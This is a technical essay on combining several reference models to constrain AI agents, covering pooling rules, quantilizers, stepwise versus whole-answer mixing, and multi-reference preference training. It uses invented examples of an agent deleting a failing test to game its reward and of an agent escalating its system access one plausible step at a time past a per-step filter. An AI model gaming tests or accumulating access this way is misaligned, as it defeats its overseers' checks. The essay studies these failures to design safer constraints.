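Statisticians have long studied this veto in work on merging experts' probabilities, which Genest and Zidek (1986) reviewed critically in *Combining Probability Distributions*. The best-known merging rule is the arithmetic average, or linear pool, which Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace to a 1961 paper by Stone and perhaps to Laplace. The linear pool gives no single expert a veto. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* compares it to a random dictatorship, in which a lottery picks one expert and the group adopts that expert's view.

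The logarithmic pool gives every expert a veto, and its users have disagreed about whether this is desirable. Dietrich and List define the rule only for experts who give every possibility a positive probability, so that vetoes can't rule out every possibility. Allard, Comunian and Renard (2012), in *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience*, call the veto the "0/1 forcing property". Geologists combine evidence from sources such as drill cores and seismic surveys to estimate the type of rock at a given place, and the property helps them reproduce the order in which sediments are laid down. It can also produce a deadlock when one source gives a rock type probability zero and another gives it probability one.

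Allard and colleagues suggest keeping all probabilities within a range such as 0.001 to 0.999, which prevents deadlock by weakening the veto. No reference could then put one action's log-probability more than ln 999, or about 6.9 nats, below another's, and no single penalty of strength β could exceed 6.9β for any action. Softmax also keeps probabilities above zero but sets no fixed floor, so language models can come arbitrarily close to a deadlock without reaching it.

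Despite that risk, the logarithmic pool gave the best predictions in the simulations by Allard and colleagues, and the linear pool gave the worst. The logarithmic pool also has a theoretical advantage called external Bayesianity. If all the experts receive the same new evidence, updating their opinions before pooling them gives the same result as pooling them first and then updating.

Rewards enter the optimal policy the same way evidence enters a forecast, so the property carries over to agents. A developer could train a separate agent against each reference, each with penalty strength β, and take the geometric mixture of the agents. This mixture would have the same optimum as one agent trained against all the references with total strength β. With arithmetic averaging, the order of training and averaging matters. If the reward wrongly gives 1 for deleting the test and β is 1, averaging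 two separately trained agents gives a deletion rate of 20%, while training one agent against the averaged references gives 23%.

### Products of experts

Hinton (1999), in *Products of Experts*, proposed building a model by multiplying the probabilities from several simpler models, called experts, and renormalizing. Each expert can specialize in one constraint. In a model of English sentences, one expert might check that the tenses agree and another that subject and verb agree in number. A sentence that violates only one of these constraints still gets a low probability from one expert, and therefore a low probability overall. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto describe how any expert can veto a point by giving it a density of zero, and warn against including overconfident experts.

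*Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) describes a simple but inefficient way to sample from a product of experts. Each expert draws a sample independently, and they all draw again until their samples match. With the two references in the software example, the samples would match in 32% of rounds, and the matching action would be C only 0.06% of the time. This is below C's 0.1% probability under reference 2, whereas the geometric mixture can never give an action a lower probability than both references do. The product multiplies the references' full probabilities, while the geometric mixture multiplies their square roots.

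A plain product is stricter, but it also counts repeated evidence twice. Two copies of reference 1, multiplied together, would fix the code 66% of the time instead of 50%. Dietrich and List consider multiplying appropriate when the experts hold separate private information, because the group then knows more than any member. They consider the geometric average appropriate when the experts all interpret the same information, because agreement then adds nothing new. Language models trained on largely the same text are closer to the second case, so the geometric average suits them better. (*Opinion Pooling*, a recent survey by Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), treats the geometric rule as a kind of multiplicative pooling.)

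Products of experts also differ from reference policies in how they are trained. Hinton trains the experts together, so they learn to disagree about data that never occur. One expert may give nonsense a high probability as long as another gives it a very low one. Existing models that a designer picks as references haven't been trained together in this way. They might disagree about harmful actions, which helps, or about useful ones, which the veto would then block.

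### Stricter rules, and one bad reference

A designer can make the veto stronger by choosing a different pooling rule. The harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average reciprocal, so small values dominate it. With k equally weighted references, it is at most k times the smallest probability any reference gives the action. The pointwise minimum is that smallest probability. Dividing either result by its total over all actions gives a distribution. The designer can instead leave the minimum unnormalized and let the agent abstain with the remaining probability.

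The next table gives the probability of deleting the test under each rule, with equal weights and no reward. In the last column, a bad reference replaces reference 1, while reference 2 stays the same. The bad reference deletes the test 99% of the time, fixes the code 0.5%, asks a colleague 0.4% and turns off the check 0.1%. All the figures are original calculations on these invented references, not experimental results.

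| Pooling rule | Original references | Bad reference in place of reference 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10% | 50% |
| Geometric mean, normalized | 1.7% | 24% |
| Harmonic mean, normalized | 0.25% | 9.2% |
| Minimum, normalized | 0.14% | 9.1% |
| Minimum, not normalized, otherwise abstain | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With the original references, the choice of rule changes the rate by a factor of up to 100. In this example, the harmonic approximation of Le and colleagues gives a reference a stronger veto than the exact solution does. The difference between the rules grows as reference 2 becomes stricter. If reference 2 cut its probability of deleting the test from 0.1% to 0.001% and moved the rest to turning off the check, the rate would fall about tenfold, to 0.17%, under the geometric rule and about a hundredfold under the harmonic and minimum rules.

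Every rule that normalizes fails with the bad reference. Under the geometric rule, deleting the test becomes 14 times as likely. The higher probability that the bad reference gives this action raises its geometric mean by a factor of only 2.2. The rest comes from the normalizer, which falls from 0.822 to 0.130 because the references no longer agree on any good action. This multiplies every action's probability by another 6.3. The chance of turning off the check therefore rises from 1.7% to 11%, even though neither reference's probability for it has changed. Dietrich and List note that renormalizing makes the pooled probability of an event depend on more than the individual probabilities of that event.

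*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) describes a related effect inside a single model, where adding the logits of disagreeing components makes the combined answer more confident than the components justify.

Under the minimum, all of the increase comes from normalization. The smallest probability for deleting the test is 0.001 in both columns, but the overlap, which is the sum of the smallest probabilities, falls from 0.702 to 0.011. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) proves guarantees for the normalized minimum of two models and shows that their overlap equals one minus their total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

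Normalizing is equivalent to having the agent draw actions from reference 2 until it accepts one. It accepts an action with probability equal to the other reference's probability for that action divided by reference 2's, capped at 1. On each attempt, the chance of drawing and accepting a given action is then the smaller of its two probabilities. With the bad reference, 98.9% of attempts fail, so the agent needs about 90 attempts on average. Retrying until one succeeds raises the chance of deleting the test from 0.1% to 9%. An agent that stops after one failed attempt keeps that chance at 0.1%, but it almost always abstains. With the original references, it would abstain in 30% of cases.

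The unnormalized minimum gives any class of actions at most the probability that the strictest reference gives it, and the designer need not know which reference is strictest. This assumes that abstaining is harmless and that the agent has no incentive to avoid it. Suppose developers treat abstention as one more action and then optimize with a total strength of 1. If deleting the test earns a reward of 1 and everything else, including abstaining, earns 0, the agent with the bad reference deletes the test 0.27% of the time, the same as under reference 2 alone. If every answer also earns 5 more than abstaining, the rate rises to 14%.

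Adding a penalty can make an agent less safe, as the bad reference shows. Under reference 2 alone, with strength β, deleting the test needs a reward advantage of 5.99β to become as likely as fixing the code. The bad reference strongly prefers deleting, so adding it at full strength contributes −5.29β and lowers the required advantage to 0.70β. If reference 2 gave deleting a probability of exactly zero, the bad reference could not offset it. But setting every probability below 1% to zero would not help either, because the bad reference would keep only C and reference 2 would keep only A, B and D, leaving no action available under both. Allard and colleagues describe this deadlock.

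### A quantilizer with several references

Quantilizer caps offer another way to combine references. If each reference has its own fraction qᵢ, the lowest cap limits each action:

π(a) ≤ minᵢ ρᵢ(a)/qᵢ

For any cost that is never negative, the bound for a single reference then becomes

Σ π(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/qᵢ) · Σ ρᵢ(a) · c(a), for every reference i

All the bounds hold at once, so the agent is safe if at least one reference has a low enough expected cost, even if the designer doesn't know which one. Taylor's optimality argument also applies, so the best policy within the caps gives the highest-ranked action as much probability as its cap allows, then does the same for the next, until the probabilities add up to 1.

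The agent's probabilities can add up to 1 only if the caps add up to at least 1, which is always true with a single reference. If every reference has the same q, the caps add up to the overlap divided by q, so q can be no larger than the overlap. The original references have an overlap of 0.702, so at q = 0.5 the caps add up to 1.40, which leaves room for optimization. If the reward ranks deleting the test first, then fixing the code, then asking a colleague, the agent deletes the test 0.2%, fixes the code 80% and asks 19.8% of the time. These figures don't depend on the size of the reward error, whereas with two KL penalties of total strength 0.2, a reward error of 1 raised deletion to 72%.

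At q = 0.8 the caps total only 0.88, so any policy that satisfies them must abstain at least 12% of the time. At q = 0.702 the caps are as strict as they can be without forcing abstention, and the normalized minimum is the only policy that satisfies them without abstaining. The reward then has no influence on which non-abstaining policy is chosen, so the normalized minimum is the counterpart of plain imitation for several references.

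Vyas and colleagues use caps of this kind in one of their methods for copyright protection. The method draws an output from a base model and accepts it with a probability chosen to keep the output's probability within a fixed multiple of its probability under each reference. It redraws until an output is accepted, which divides every cap by the acceptance rate. The guarantee therefore weakens when the references and the base model disagree.

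With the bad reference included, a common q can be at most 0.011 if the agent is never to abstain. At that q, the agent's expected cost is only guaranteed to be at most 91 times that of the better reference. Unequal fractions give a much tighter bound. With q₁ = 0.01 for the bad reference and q₂ = 0.8 for reference 2, the caps are 50% for fixing the code, 40% for asking a colleague, 0.125% for deleting the test and 10% for turning off the check. These add up to just over 100%, so the agent never has to abstain, and its expected cost is at most 1.25 times that of reference 2. But the designer has to know which reference is the bad one to choose those fractions.

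## Agreement on each step and agreement on the whole answer

The results so far treat an answer or a plan as a single choice, but language models write one token at a time and agents take one action at a time. The simplest way to combine references is therefore to take the geometric mean of their next-token probabilities, renormalize, draw a token and repeat. This is easy to compute, since the models already output next-token probabilities. But it generally doesn't produce the geometric mixture of whole answers, which is the optimum under several KL penalties, because it renormalizes at every token instead of once over all complete answers.

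### A two-step example

Suppose a software agent has to update a running system. It can work on the live system (a) or on a copy (b), and both references choose each option half the time. After b, both always run the tests (z). After a, reference 1 installs the update while the system is running (x) 99% of the time and shuts the system down first (y) 1% of the time. Reference 2 chooses x 1% of the time and y 99% of the time.

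| Sequence | Reference 1 | Reference 2 | Mixed at each step | Mixed as whole sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, then x | 49.5% | 0.5% | 25% | 8.3% |
| a, then y | 0.5% | 49.5% | 25% | 8.3% |
| b, then z | 50% | 50% | 50% | 83.4% |

The references agree exactly on the first step, so stepwise mixing takes action a 50% of the time. After a, the geometric mean of 0.99 and 0.01 is 0.0995 for both x and y, and renormalizing raises each to 0.5. So half the time, the agent carries out a sequence that has a probability of only 0.5% under one of the references. Mixing whole sequences instead gives a geometric mean of 0.05 for each sequence that starts with a and 0.5 for the one that starts with b. After normalization, the agent takes action a only 17% of the time.

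The gap widens as the later disagreement gets stronger. If one reference gave x a probability of 0.999999 and y a probability of 0.000001, and the other gave the reverse, the exact mixture would take action a 0.2% of the time, while stepwise mixing would still take it half the time. If the references had no continuation of a in common, the exact mixture would never take a, but stepwise mixing would often take it, and every next action would then have zero probability.

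The missing ingredient is the normalizer G for the rest of the sequence, which is the sum, over all continuations, of the geometric mean of the references' probabilities. It is 0.199 after a and 1 after b. The exact rule for each step is

g(next token) ∝ m(next token) · G(everything after that token)

where m is the geometric mean of the next-token probabilities. Stepwise mixing leaves out the second factor. In units of reward, −ln 0.199 is 1.61 nats, so under the exact rule with total strength β, a needs a reward advantage of 1.61β to become as likely as b. Under the stepwise rule it needs none. Stepwise mixing therefore removes the incentive, described earlier, to avoid situations where the references disagree.

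Training can preserve the effect if it penalizes early tokens for the divergence they lead to later. The KL divergence between two distributions over whole answers equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so the target of such training is the exact mixture. Training that penalizes each token only for its own divergence leads to stepwise mixing, as does averaging the references' logits during generation.

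### What exact sampling needs

No one can compute G for a language model by listing every continuation, so exact sampling needs either an estimate of future agreement or many weighted samples. Much recent work concerns the special case where the references are copies of one model and the target is that model's probability for a whole answer, raised to a power and renormalized. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proved that sharpening each token's distribution separately (low-temperature sampling) does not sample from this target. Low-temperature sampling favors tokens with many mediocre continuations, while the target favors tokens with a few very likely ones.

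Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, proved the counterpart of the formula above for this case and illustrated it with a small example. A model asked for 2 + 2 starts by guessing 60% of the time and by planning 40% of the time. It is right 55% of the time after guessing and 95% of the time after planning. Raising each step's probabilities to the fourth power reduces the chance of planning to 16.5%. Raising the probabilities of whole answers to the fourth power increases it to 55%, because nearly all the probability after planning is on one answer.

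Their method estimates the missing factor by taking the eight most likely candidates for the next step, writing eight trial continuations of each, and favoring candidates whose continuations have high probability under the model. On a set of 500 competition math problems, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, solved 50% with ordinary sampling, 63% with low-temperature sampling, and 71% with this method. An earlier method, which repeatedly rewrites parts of a draft, did about as well but took up to ten times as long. On graduate-level science questions, however, another model scored 43% with low-temperature sampling and 36% with the new method. Ji and colleagues also warn that the method could sharpen a base model's hazardous tendencies as effectively as its mathematical ability.

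The other approach, sequential Monte Carlo, also works for different references. The sampler writes several answers in parallel, drawing each next token from the stepwise mixture. At every step, it multiplies each answer's weight by the normalizer that stepwise mixing divided out. It can also copy partial answers with high weights and drop those with low ones. At the end, it picks one answer with probability proportional to its weight.

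In the two-step example, a sequence through *a* ends with a weight of 0.199 and one through *b* with a weight of 1. With one sample, the weights make no difference and the agent takes *a* 50% of the time. This falls to 33% with two samples, 19% with ten and 17% with an unlimited number. *Power-SMC* (2026) uses such weights for a single model. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) combines the two approaches by training a function to estimate the future value of a partial answer, so the sampler can concentrate on promising ones.

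Ten samples are too few if the references agree only on something that both rarely do. Suppose both choose b one time in a thousand, and G after a is 0.0001. The exact mixture takes b 91% of the time, but in 99% of runs none of the ten samples will include b, and the agent will take a. Sampling error here pushes the agent toward disagreement, which is unsafe. The average weight still gives the designer some warning, because it is an unbiased estimate of G and will be very low in such a run.

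Models that don't write from left to right have a similar problem. Discrete diffusion models, for example, start with fully masked text and fill it in gradually. *Discrete Feynman-Kac Correctors* (Hasan, Ohanesian and colleagues, 2026) derives the weights needed to sample from products and geometric averages of such models. Each update of the product needs only one pass through each model and no further training.

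### Measurements on language models

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of mixing in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*. They gave GPT-2, an early language model, the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for completions that were likely under both. They generated 200 completions and scored each in two ways, by multiplying the two prompts' probabilities at every token and renormalizing, and by multiplying their probabilities for the whole completion.

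Stepwise scoring underrated "Carl Sagan" and overrated "a great guy", which starts with words that are common after either prompt but is an unlikely completion as a whole. As a check, Chan and colleagues scored the same completions under the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The whole-answer scores correlated with these scores at 0.96, and the stepwise scores at 0.09, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

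They then tested several pooling rules on tasks with checkable answers, using models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when one model combines two prompts, with ten weighted samples.

| Rule | Word sorting, Llama | School math, Phi | School math, Qwen | Multiple choice, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompt alone | 37.1 | 15.4 | 84.8 | 58.3 |
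| Minimum, normalized | 43.2 | 28.4 | 79.1 | 57.2 |
| Geometric mean | 41.2 | 33.1 | 77.2 | 54.5 |
| Arithmetic mean | 37.5 | 3.9 | 75.0 | 49.7 |

The minimum and the geometric mean beat the arithmetic mean throughout. An exact arithmetic mixture can't be more accurate than the better of its two prompts, because its accuracy is the average of theirs. The minimum and the geometric mean are stricter rules, and they can beat the better prompt when both prompts give the right answer some probability and err in different ways. But both rules scored below the better prompt for Qwen on school math, and neither rule helped on the multiple-choice questions.

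Part of the gain came from correcting the stepwise rule. On word sorting with Phi, stepwise geometric mixing scored 26.2%, the same as the better prompt, and the weighted samples raised this to 28.5%. Accuracy under the stricter rules tended to rise over the first few samples and level off at about ten. The added time was moderate. Writing a structured document with Llama took 0.3 seconds with a single prompt, 1.9 seconds with stepwise mixing and 4.6 seconds with ten samples. These tests measured accuracy rather than harm, and the errors of two prompts on a sorting task may not resemble the faults of two reference policies.

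A simpler option is to generate candidates by any method and combine the references only when choosing among them. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) does this for ARC, a set of visual puzzles. It presents each puzzle to the same model in several transformed versions, multiplies each candidate solution's probabilities across the versions, and submits the two candidates with the highest products. This scored 71.6%, compared with 66.6% for averaging the probabilities. The product applies to whole answers, so it doesn't require estimating how a partial answer will continue, but the method can't choose an answer outside the candidates.

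### Models with different vocabularies

References from different developers usually divide text into different tokens, so their next-token probabilities can't be compared directly. Chan and colleagues convert each model into one that predicts the next byte. This works for any pair of models but is slow, at 76 to 155 seconds per document with ten samples. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) converts each model into one that uses only the tokens all the models share. Qwen2.5-3B has about 152,000 tokens and Falcon3-7B about 131,000, and they share 63,552. In theory the conversion leaves each model's probability for any text unchanged, and a fast approximation was almost as accurate as the original models. Combining the two models this way was about as accurate as combining them byte by byte, and faster.

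Chijiwa and colleagues multiply the converted models token by token, so theirs is a stepwise mixture. Such a mixture depends on how the vocabulary divides the text into tokens. If each of the three sequences in the two-step example were a single token, stepwise mixing would take "a" 17% of the time instead of 50%. Under the exact mixture, a text's probability does not depend on how the models divide it.

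### Plans made of plausible steps

Checking an agent's actions one at a time can allow a sequence that one of the references would almost never produce. Suppose an agent can request slightly more access to a company's systems at each of ten steps, or stop. At each step, reference 1 makes the request 90% of the time and reference 2 makes it 30% of the time. After stopping, both behave identically. A filter that blocks any action to which some reference gives less than 10% probability would allow all ten requests, but reference 2 makes all ten only about once in 169,000 attempts.

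An agent using stepwise geometric mixing makes all ten requests 1.6% of the time. Mixing whole plans lowers this to 0.26%, which is still about 440 times reference 2's rate, because reference 1 makes all ten requests 35% of the time. Mixing whole plans restores the penalty for future disagreement, but when a reference gives a plan a low but nonzero probability, the plan becomes less likely and is not ruled out.

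Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, studied the same problem in simulated control tasks. They trained one policy for each of two tasks and aimed to combine the policies to maximize the average of the two rewards. Each task gave a reward of 1 at a place where the other gave nothing, and both gave 0.75 at a third place. The best combined policy goes to the third place, where the average reward is 0.75 instead of 0.5. In the version with a moving point, both policies preferred to go down and to the left, toward their own targets, so their stepwise product did too, although the two policies disagreed about where to go after that. Hunt and colleagues call this product "optimistic" because it assumes that the agent can achieve both policies' future rewards at once.

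Hunt and colleagues correct for this by learning how much the policies will diverge after each action and subtracting that from the action's value. In principle, this recovers the optimal policy exactly. In the experiments, the corrected agent reached the shared reward with the point, a simulated arm and a four-legged body, while the stepwise product did poorly. The correction averages over chance events in the environment because the agent can control only its actions. They note that the correction becomes much harder to learn with more than two policies.

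Soft optimization can also work on whole policies from the start. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the quantilizer to Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step decisions, by choosing a policy for the whole process while limiting an unknown penalty. Its algorithm runs in polynomial time, which makes it practical for small problems, but a language agent has far too many possible situations to list.

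The unnormalized minimum is safe even when the agent applies it one step at a time, because the product of the smallest probabilities at each step can't exceed any single reference's probability for the whole plan. In the access example, the agent makes all ten requests no more often than reference 2 does. But it abstains in 86% of attempts, compared with 72% when it takes the minimum over whole plans. Longer tasks generally leave less overlap under either method.

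## Training language models against several references

Combining references while a model writes requires running all of them for every answer. Training can instead build the combination into one model, which then takes no more compute to run than any other model of its size. Researchers have trained language models this way mainly to make them more accurate or helpful, so the results provide less evidence about safety than one might expect from the method.

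### The harmonic-mean method

Le, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, introduced the method, known as MRPO. Their objective is the one examined earlier, a reward minus β times a weighted average of the reverse KL divergences from the references. Instead of solving it exactly, they replaced the penalty with a larger one that is easier to handle. An average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so

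Σᵢ wᵢ · ln( π(a)/ρᵢ(a) ) ≤ ln( Σᵢ wᵢ · π(a)/ρᵢ(a) ) = ln( π(a)/h(a) )

where h(a) = 1 / ( w₁/ρ₁(a) + … + wₖ/ρₖ(a) ) is the weighted harmonic mean of the references' probabilities. Overstating the penalty understates the objective, so the new objective is a lower bound on the original. It has the form of a single penalty toward h, and its best policy is h(a) · exp(r(a)/β), rescaled.

From there the method follows DPO, with h in place of the usual reference. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

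−ln σ( β · ln( π(y⁺)/h(y⁺) ) − β · ln( π(y⁻)/h(y⁻) ) )

where σ is the logistic function. The references' probabilities for a fixed set of answers never change, so developers can compute them once and then train without keeping the reference models in memory.

The lower bound is close to the original objective where the references agree. In the example of the software agent with a failing test, the harmonic and geometric means of the references' probabilities of fixing the code differ by less than 1%. But reference 1 deletes the test 19.9% of the time and reference 2 only 0.1%, so the harmonic mean for deletion is a seventh of the geometric mean. This adds about 2 nats to the penalty, which explains the stronger veto noted earlier.

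### Clipping and weighting

Le and colleagues couldn't train reliably with h unmodified. The model starts as a copy of reference 1, and its log-probability for a text can differ by hundreds of nats from that of a model from another family. At β = 0.1, a mismatch of 100 nats can add 10 to the loss for one comparison, and they saw losses of about 10 and sometimes infinite ones.

The method remedies this by keeping every other reference close to reference 1. For each answer a, it moves ln ρᵢ(a) to the nearest point between (1 + ε) · ln ρ₁(a) and (1 − ε) · ln ρ₁(a). The width ε varies by answer. In each comparison of two answers, the widths add up to a fixed maximum, usually 0.1, and the answer that is less likely under the references gets the larger width.

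This removes most of the veto. The next table shows the method applied to the choice between fixing the code and deleting the test, with equal weights and a model that starts as reference 1.

| Reference used in the loss | Reward advantage that makes deleting as likely as fixing |
|---|---|
| Reference 1 only | 0.92β |
| Geometric mean of both | 3.46β |
| Harmonic mean of both, not clipped | 5.41β |
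| Harmonic mean of both, clipped | 0.99β |

Clipping treats reference 2 as if it deleted the test 17% of the time instead of 0.1%. However close to zero reference 2's probability gets, the clipped value never falls below 16.9%, so reference 2 can't veto the deletion either. If the model starts as reference 2 instead, the clipped figure is 5.75β, compared with 5.99β for reference 2 alone. In both cases the combined reference stays close to the starting model, and the designer has to know in advance which reference to start from.

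The range is proportional to the log-probability, so it is wider for long answers. If reference 1 gives an answer a log-probability of −200 and ε is 0.05, another reference's log-probability can count as at most 10 nats lower. That is a factor of about 22,000 in probability, but it is small compared with a disagreement of hundreds of nats.

The weights also vary from one comparison to the next. Each reference's weight is proportional to the absolute difference between its log-probabilities for the two answers, so a reference that favors one answer more strongly counts for more. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers leaves this difference unchanged, so the weights don't depend on the label, contrary to Wu and Echarghaoui's objection that the method uses each training pair's label to set the weights and so encourages overfitting. The bigger problem is that a reference that strongly favors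 the wrong answer can dominate the others.

### Adding up DPO losses

A simpler alternative, Multi-DPO, calculates an ordinary DPO loss for each reference and takes a weighted average of these losses. Le and colleagues argue that MRPO is better because it corrects the model faster when all the references imply that it has ranked two answers wrongly.

In both MRPO and Multi-DPO, training on a comparison raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The references affect only the size of the step, through a factor between 0 and 1. When the model is wrong, this factor can be smaller under MRPO than under Multi-DPO, contrary to the claim that it is larger. Suppose β is 0.1 and the model gives each answer a probability of 1%. Reference 1 gives the preferred answer 1% and the rejected one 0.01%, while reference 2 gives them 0.01% and 0.005%. Both references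 favor the preferred answer more than the model does, yet the factor is 0.53 under MRPO and 0.57 under Multi-DPO.

Multi-DPO gives nearly the same updates as the exact solution when β times the disagreement between references is small. The exact solution averages the references' log-ratios and then applies the logistic function, whereas Multi-DPO applies the function before averaging. The order makes little difference in this case because the logistic function is almost a straight line near zero.

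### Results with two and three references

Le and colleagues mostly used Llama 2 and a fine-tuned version of Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters. In the version published in 2025, they compared several methods on three small preference datasets. The table gives the percentage of test comparisons that each method ranked correctly, averaged over five runs, with Llama as the starting model and Mistral as the second reference.

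| Method | General questions (364 training pairs) | AI topics (502) | Math (2,178) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Llama as the only reference | 93.9 | 94.4 | 54.8 |
| MRPO | 97.2 | 97.0 | 61.3 |
| Multi-DPO | 95.6 | 95.5 | 41.1 |
| DPO plus a KL penalty toward Mistral | 78.4 | 94.3 | 46.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on the original objective | 67.6 | 83.3 | 50.6 |

MRPO did best on all three datasets. On math, two of the multi-reference methods scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and results for MRPO and DPO varied by about 5 points between runs. The method in the last row is the only one that directly optimized the reward minus several KL penalties, and it scored lowest on two of the three datasets. Le and colleagues attribute this to the instability of reinforcement learning, so the low scores are weak evidence against the objective.

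The gain depended on which model was the second reference. On three larger datasets, adding Mistral as a reference for Llama raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points, while adding Llama as a reference for Mistral raised it by about 1 point or less. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to Mistral being the stronger model on these tasks. This looks more like learning from a better model than protection provided by agreement between two models.

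The measure complicates the comparison between DPO and MRPO. It ranks two answers by β times the log-ratio of each answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference. The reference is Llama for DPO and the combination of Llama and Mistral for MRPO. The score therefore depends partly on the references and doesn't directly show which answer the trained model is more likely to write.

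Tests of what the models wrote showed smaller but mostly positive effects. On 300 prompts from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4o judged MRPO's answer more helpful 45% of the time and DPO's 31% of the time. It did not judge whether the answers were harmful. On six standard benchmarks, models trained with three references averaged 1.0 to 1.3 points higher than models trained with DPO. With Mistral as the starting model, the score on grade-school math rose from 53.7 to 60.5, but the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 53.3 to 51.4. With TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, the average gain was only 0.2 points.

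Without clipping, accuracy on the math data fell to 45% with Llama and Mistral as references, compared with 54% for DPO. Clipping to a maximum width of 0.1 raised accuracy to 61%, while a width of 0.01 gave 55%, close to DPO. When the second reference was a fine-tuned copy of Llama, training was stable at any width, but the best gain was only 2 points. Different references were more useful than similar ones, but only after clipping had removed most of their disagreement. This is a bad trade for safety, because a reference needs to disagree with the others to veto an action.

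### Seven references and a small model

Wu and Echarghaoui tested the approach with more references and found little benefit. They trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 5,000 comparisons at a time, from a general dataset called UltraFeedback and a safety-related one called SafeRLHF. The seven references had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Yi and Phi families.

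They suspected that poor weighting was holding the method back, and tried four new schemes:

- weights proportional to each reference's accuracy on held-out comparisons
- weights proportional to how strongly it distinguishes between the answers in those comparisons
- the same measure of confidence, taken from the previous batch of training data
- a scheme that picks one reference per batch and favors those that have recently improved accuracy

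On SafeRLHF, all four schemes beat the original weights. On UltraFeedback, training with the original weights produced NaN values within five batches, and lower learning rates did not help. The scheme based on the previous batch failed in the same way until Wu and Echarghaoui changed it to use only the highest-weighted reference each time, which made it ordinary DPO within each batch.

Ordinary DPO with one reference still did better. On SafeRLHF, six of the seven references each beat every combination when used alone. On UltraFeedback, only Multi-DPO with accuracy weighting had a higher average than the single references, and three runs were too few to establish the difference firmly. The seventh reference was Phi-3, the largest model, which was often confident and wrong. Confidence-based weighting schemes gave it most of the weight and did about as poorly as Phi-3 alone. Multi-DPO also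 did at least as well as MRPO under nearly every weighting scheme, the opposite of what Le and colleagues found.

Wu and Echarghaoui offer two explanations. The first is that several KL terms pull the model in conflicting directions and obscure the signal from the preference data. This can't be true of any single comparison, because every reference pushes the model in the same direction and affects only the size of the step. References can still distort training by changing which comparisons count most. The second explanation is that a reference mainly keeps the model's language coherent, while nearly all of the learning comes from the preference data, so one reference is enough.

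The experiment's settings suggest another reason the choice of reference made so little difference. Wu and Echarghaoui divided each answer's log-probability by its length, to avoid favoring long answers, and set β to 0.1. For a 200-token answer, this is equivalent to a penalty strength of 0.0005 on the whole answer. If a reference favors the preferred answer by 0.5 nats per token, the factor that sets the size of the first training step rises only from 0.50 to 0.51. A penalty this weak hardly constrains the model, whichever reference it uses.

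With such small differences, Multi-DPO should be very close to the exact solution, so these results probably apply to the exact method too. But they don't explain why the combinations did worse. If the references barely affect the updates, combining several should make little difference, except where one of them has extreme probabilities, as Phi-3 may have had. The failed runs are also hard to explain, because the factor can't exceed 1. Wu and Echarghaoui point out that MRPO subtracts two quantities that each behave like a minimum over the references, which makes the result sensitive to tiny changes. That could make training erratic, but it would not by itself produce invalid numbers, which may instead come from a fault in the numerical implementation.

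They acknowledge the study's other limits. It used three random seeds for one dataset and five for the other, a single pass through the data, and no full search over β or the learning rate. The references also performed about equally well, which left little to gain from combining them. A larger model with references that have clearly different strengths might benefit more, as Llama did from Mistral. The study still weakens the case for multiple references as a general way to improve accuracy. It provides almost no evidence about a veto, because the penalty was too weak for one to matter.

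### What a preference loss enforces

Neither study measured how often a trained model does something harmful that one of its references rejects. In their 2025 version, Le and colleagues say that using several references should make a model less prone to reward hacking (exploiting errors in the reward), but none of their experiments tests this. A direct test would reward an action that one reference often takes and another almost never takes, then compare models trained against each reference alone with a model trained against both, keeping the total penalty strength the same.

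Accuracy on preference data is a poor substitute for such a test, because the loss depends only on the answers in the data. If the software agent's training data compare only fixing the code with asking a colleague, the loss depends only on the ratio between those two probabilities. A model that deletes the test 90% of the time then has the same loss as one that never does, provided both have the same ratio of fixing to asking. The trained model would probably keep deleting tests about as often as the model it started from. If it started as reference 1, that is about a fifth of the time, and the low probability that reference 2 gives to deleting the test would have no effect.

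The veto can also fail for answers that are in the data. If a careless annotator prefers deleting the test to fixing the code, the loss keeps falling as the model favors deletion more strongly, without ever reaching a minimum. For any given model, a strict reference lowers this loss and so makes the next step toward deletion smaller, but it does not set a stopping point. In the theory, the stopping point comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which annotators sometimes choose the other answer. A dataset with one label per comparison does not record this directly, so the limit has to come from stopping early or from other comparisons that pull the model the other way.

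Sampling new answers from the geometric mixture would help with the first problem. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, which derives the exact solution, describes an algorithm that collects comparisons between answers sampled this way, fits a reward model to the comparisons, and optimizes the policy against that reward. This covers the answers that are plausible under all the references, but it requires sampling from the mixture over whole answers, which is difficult.

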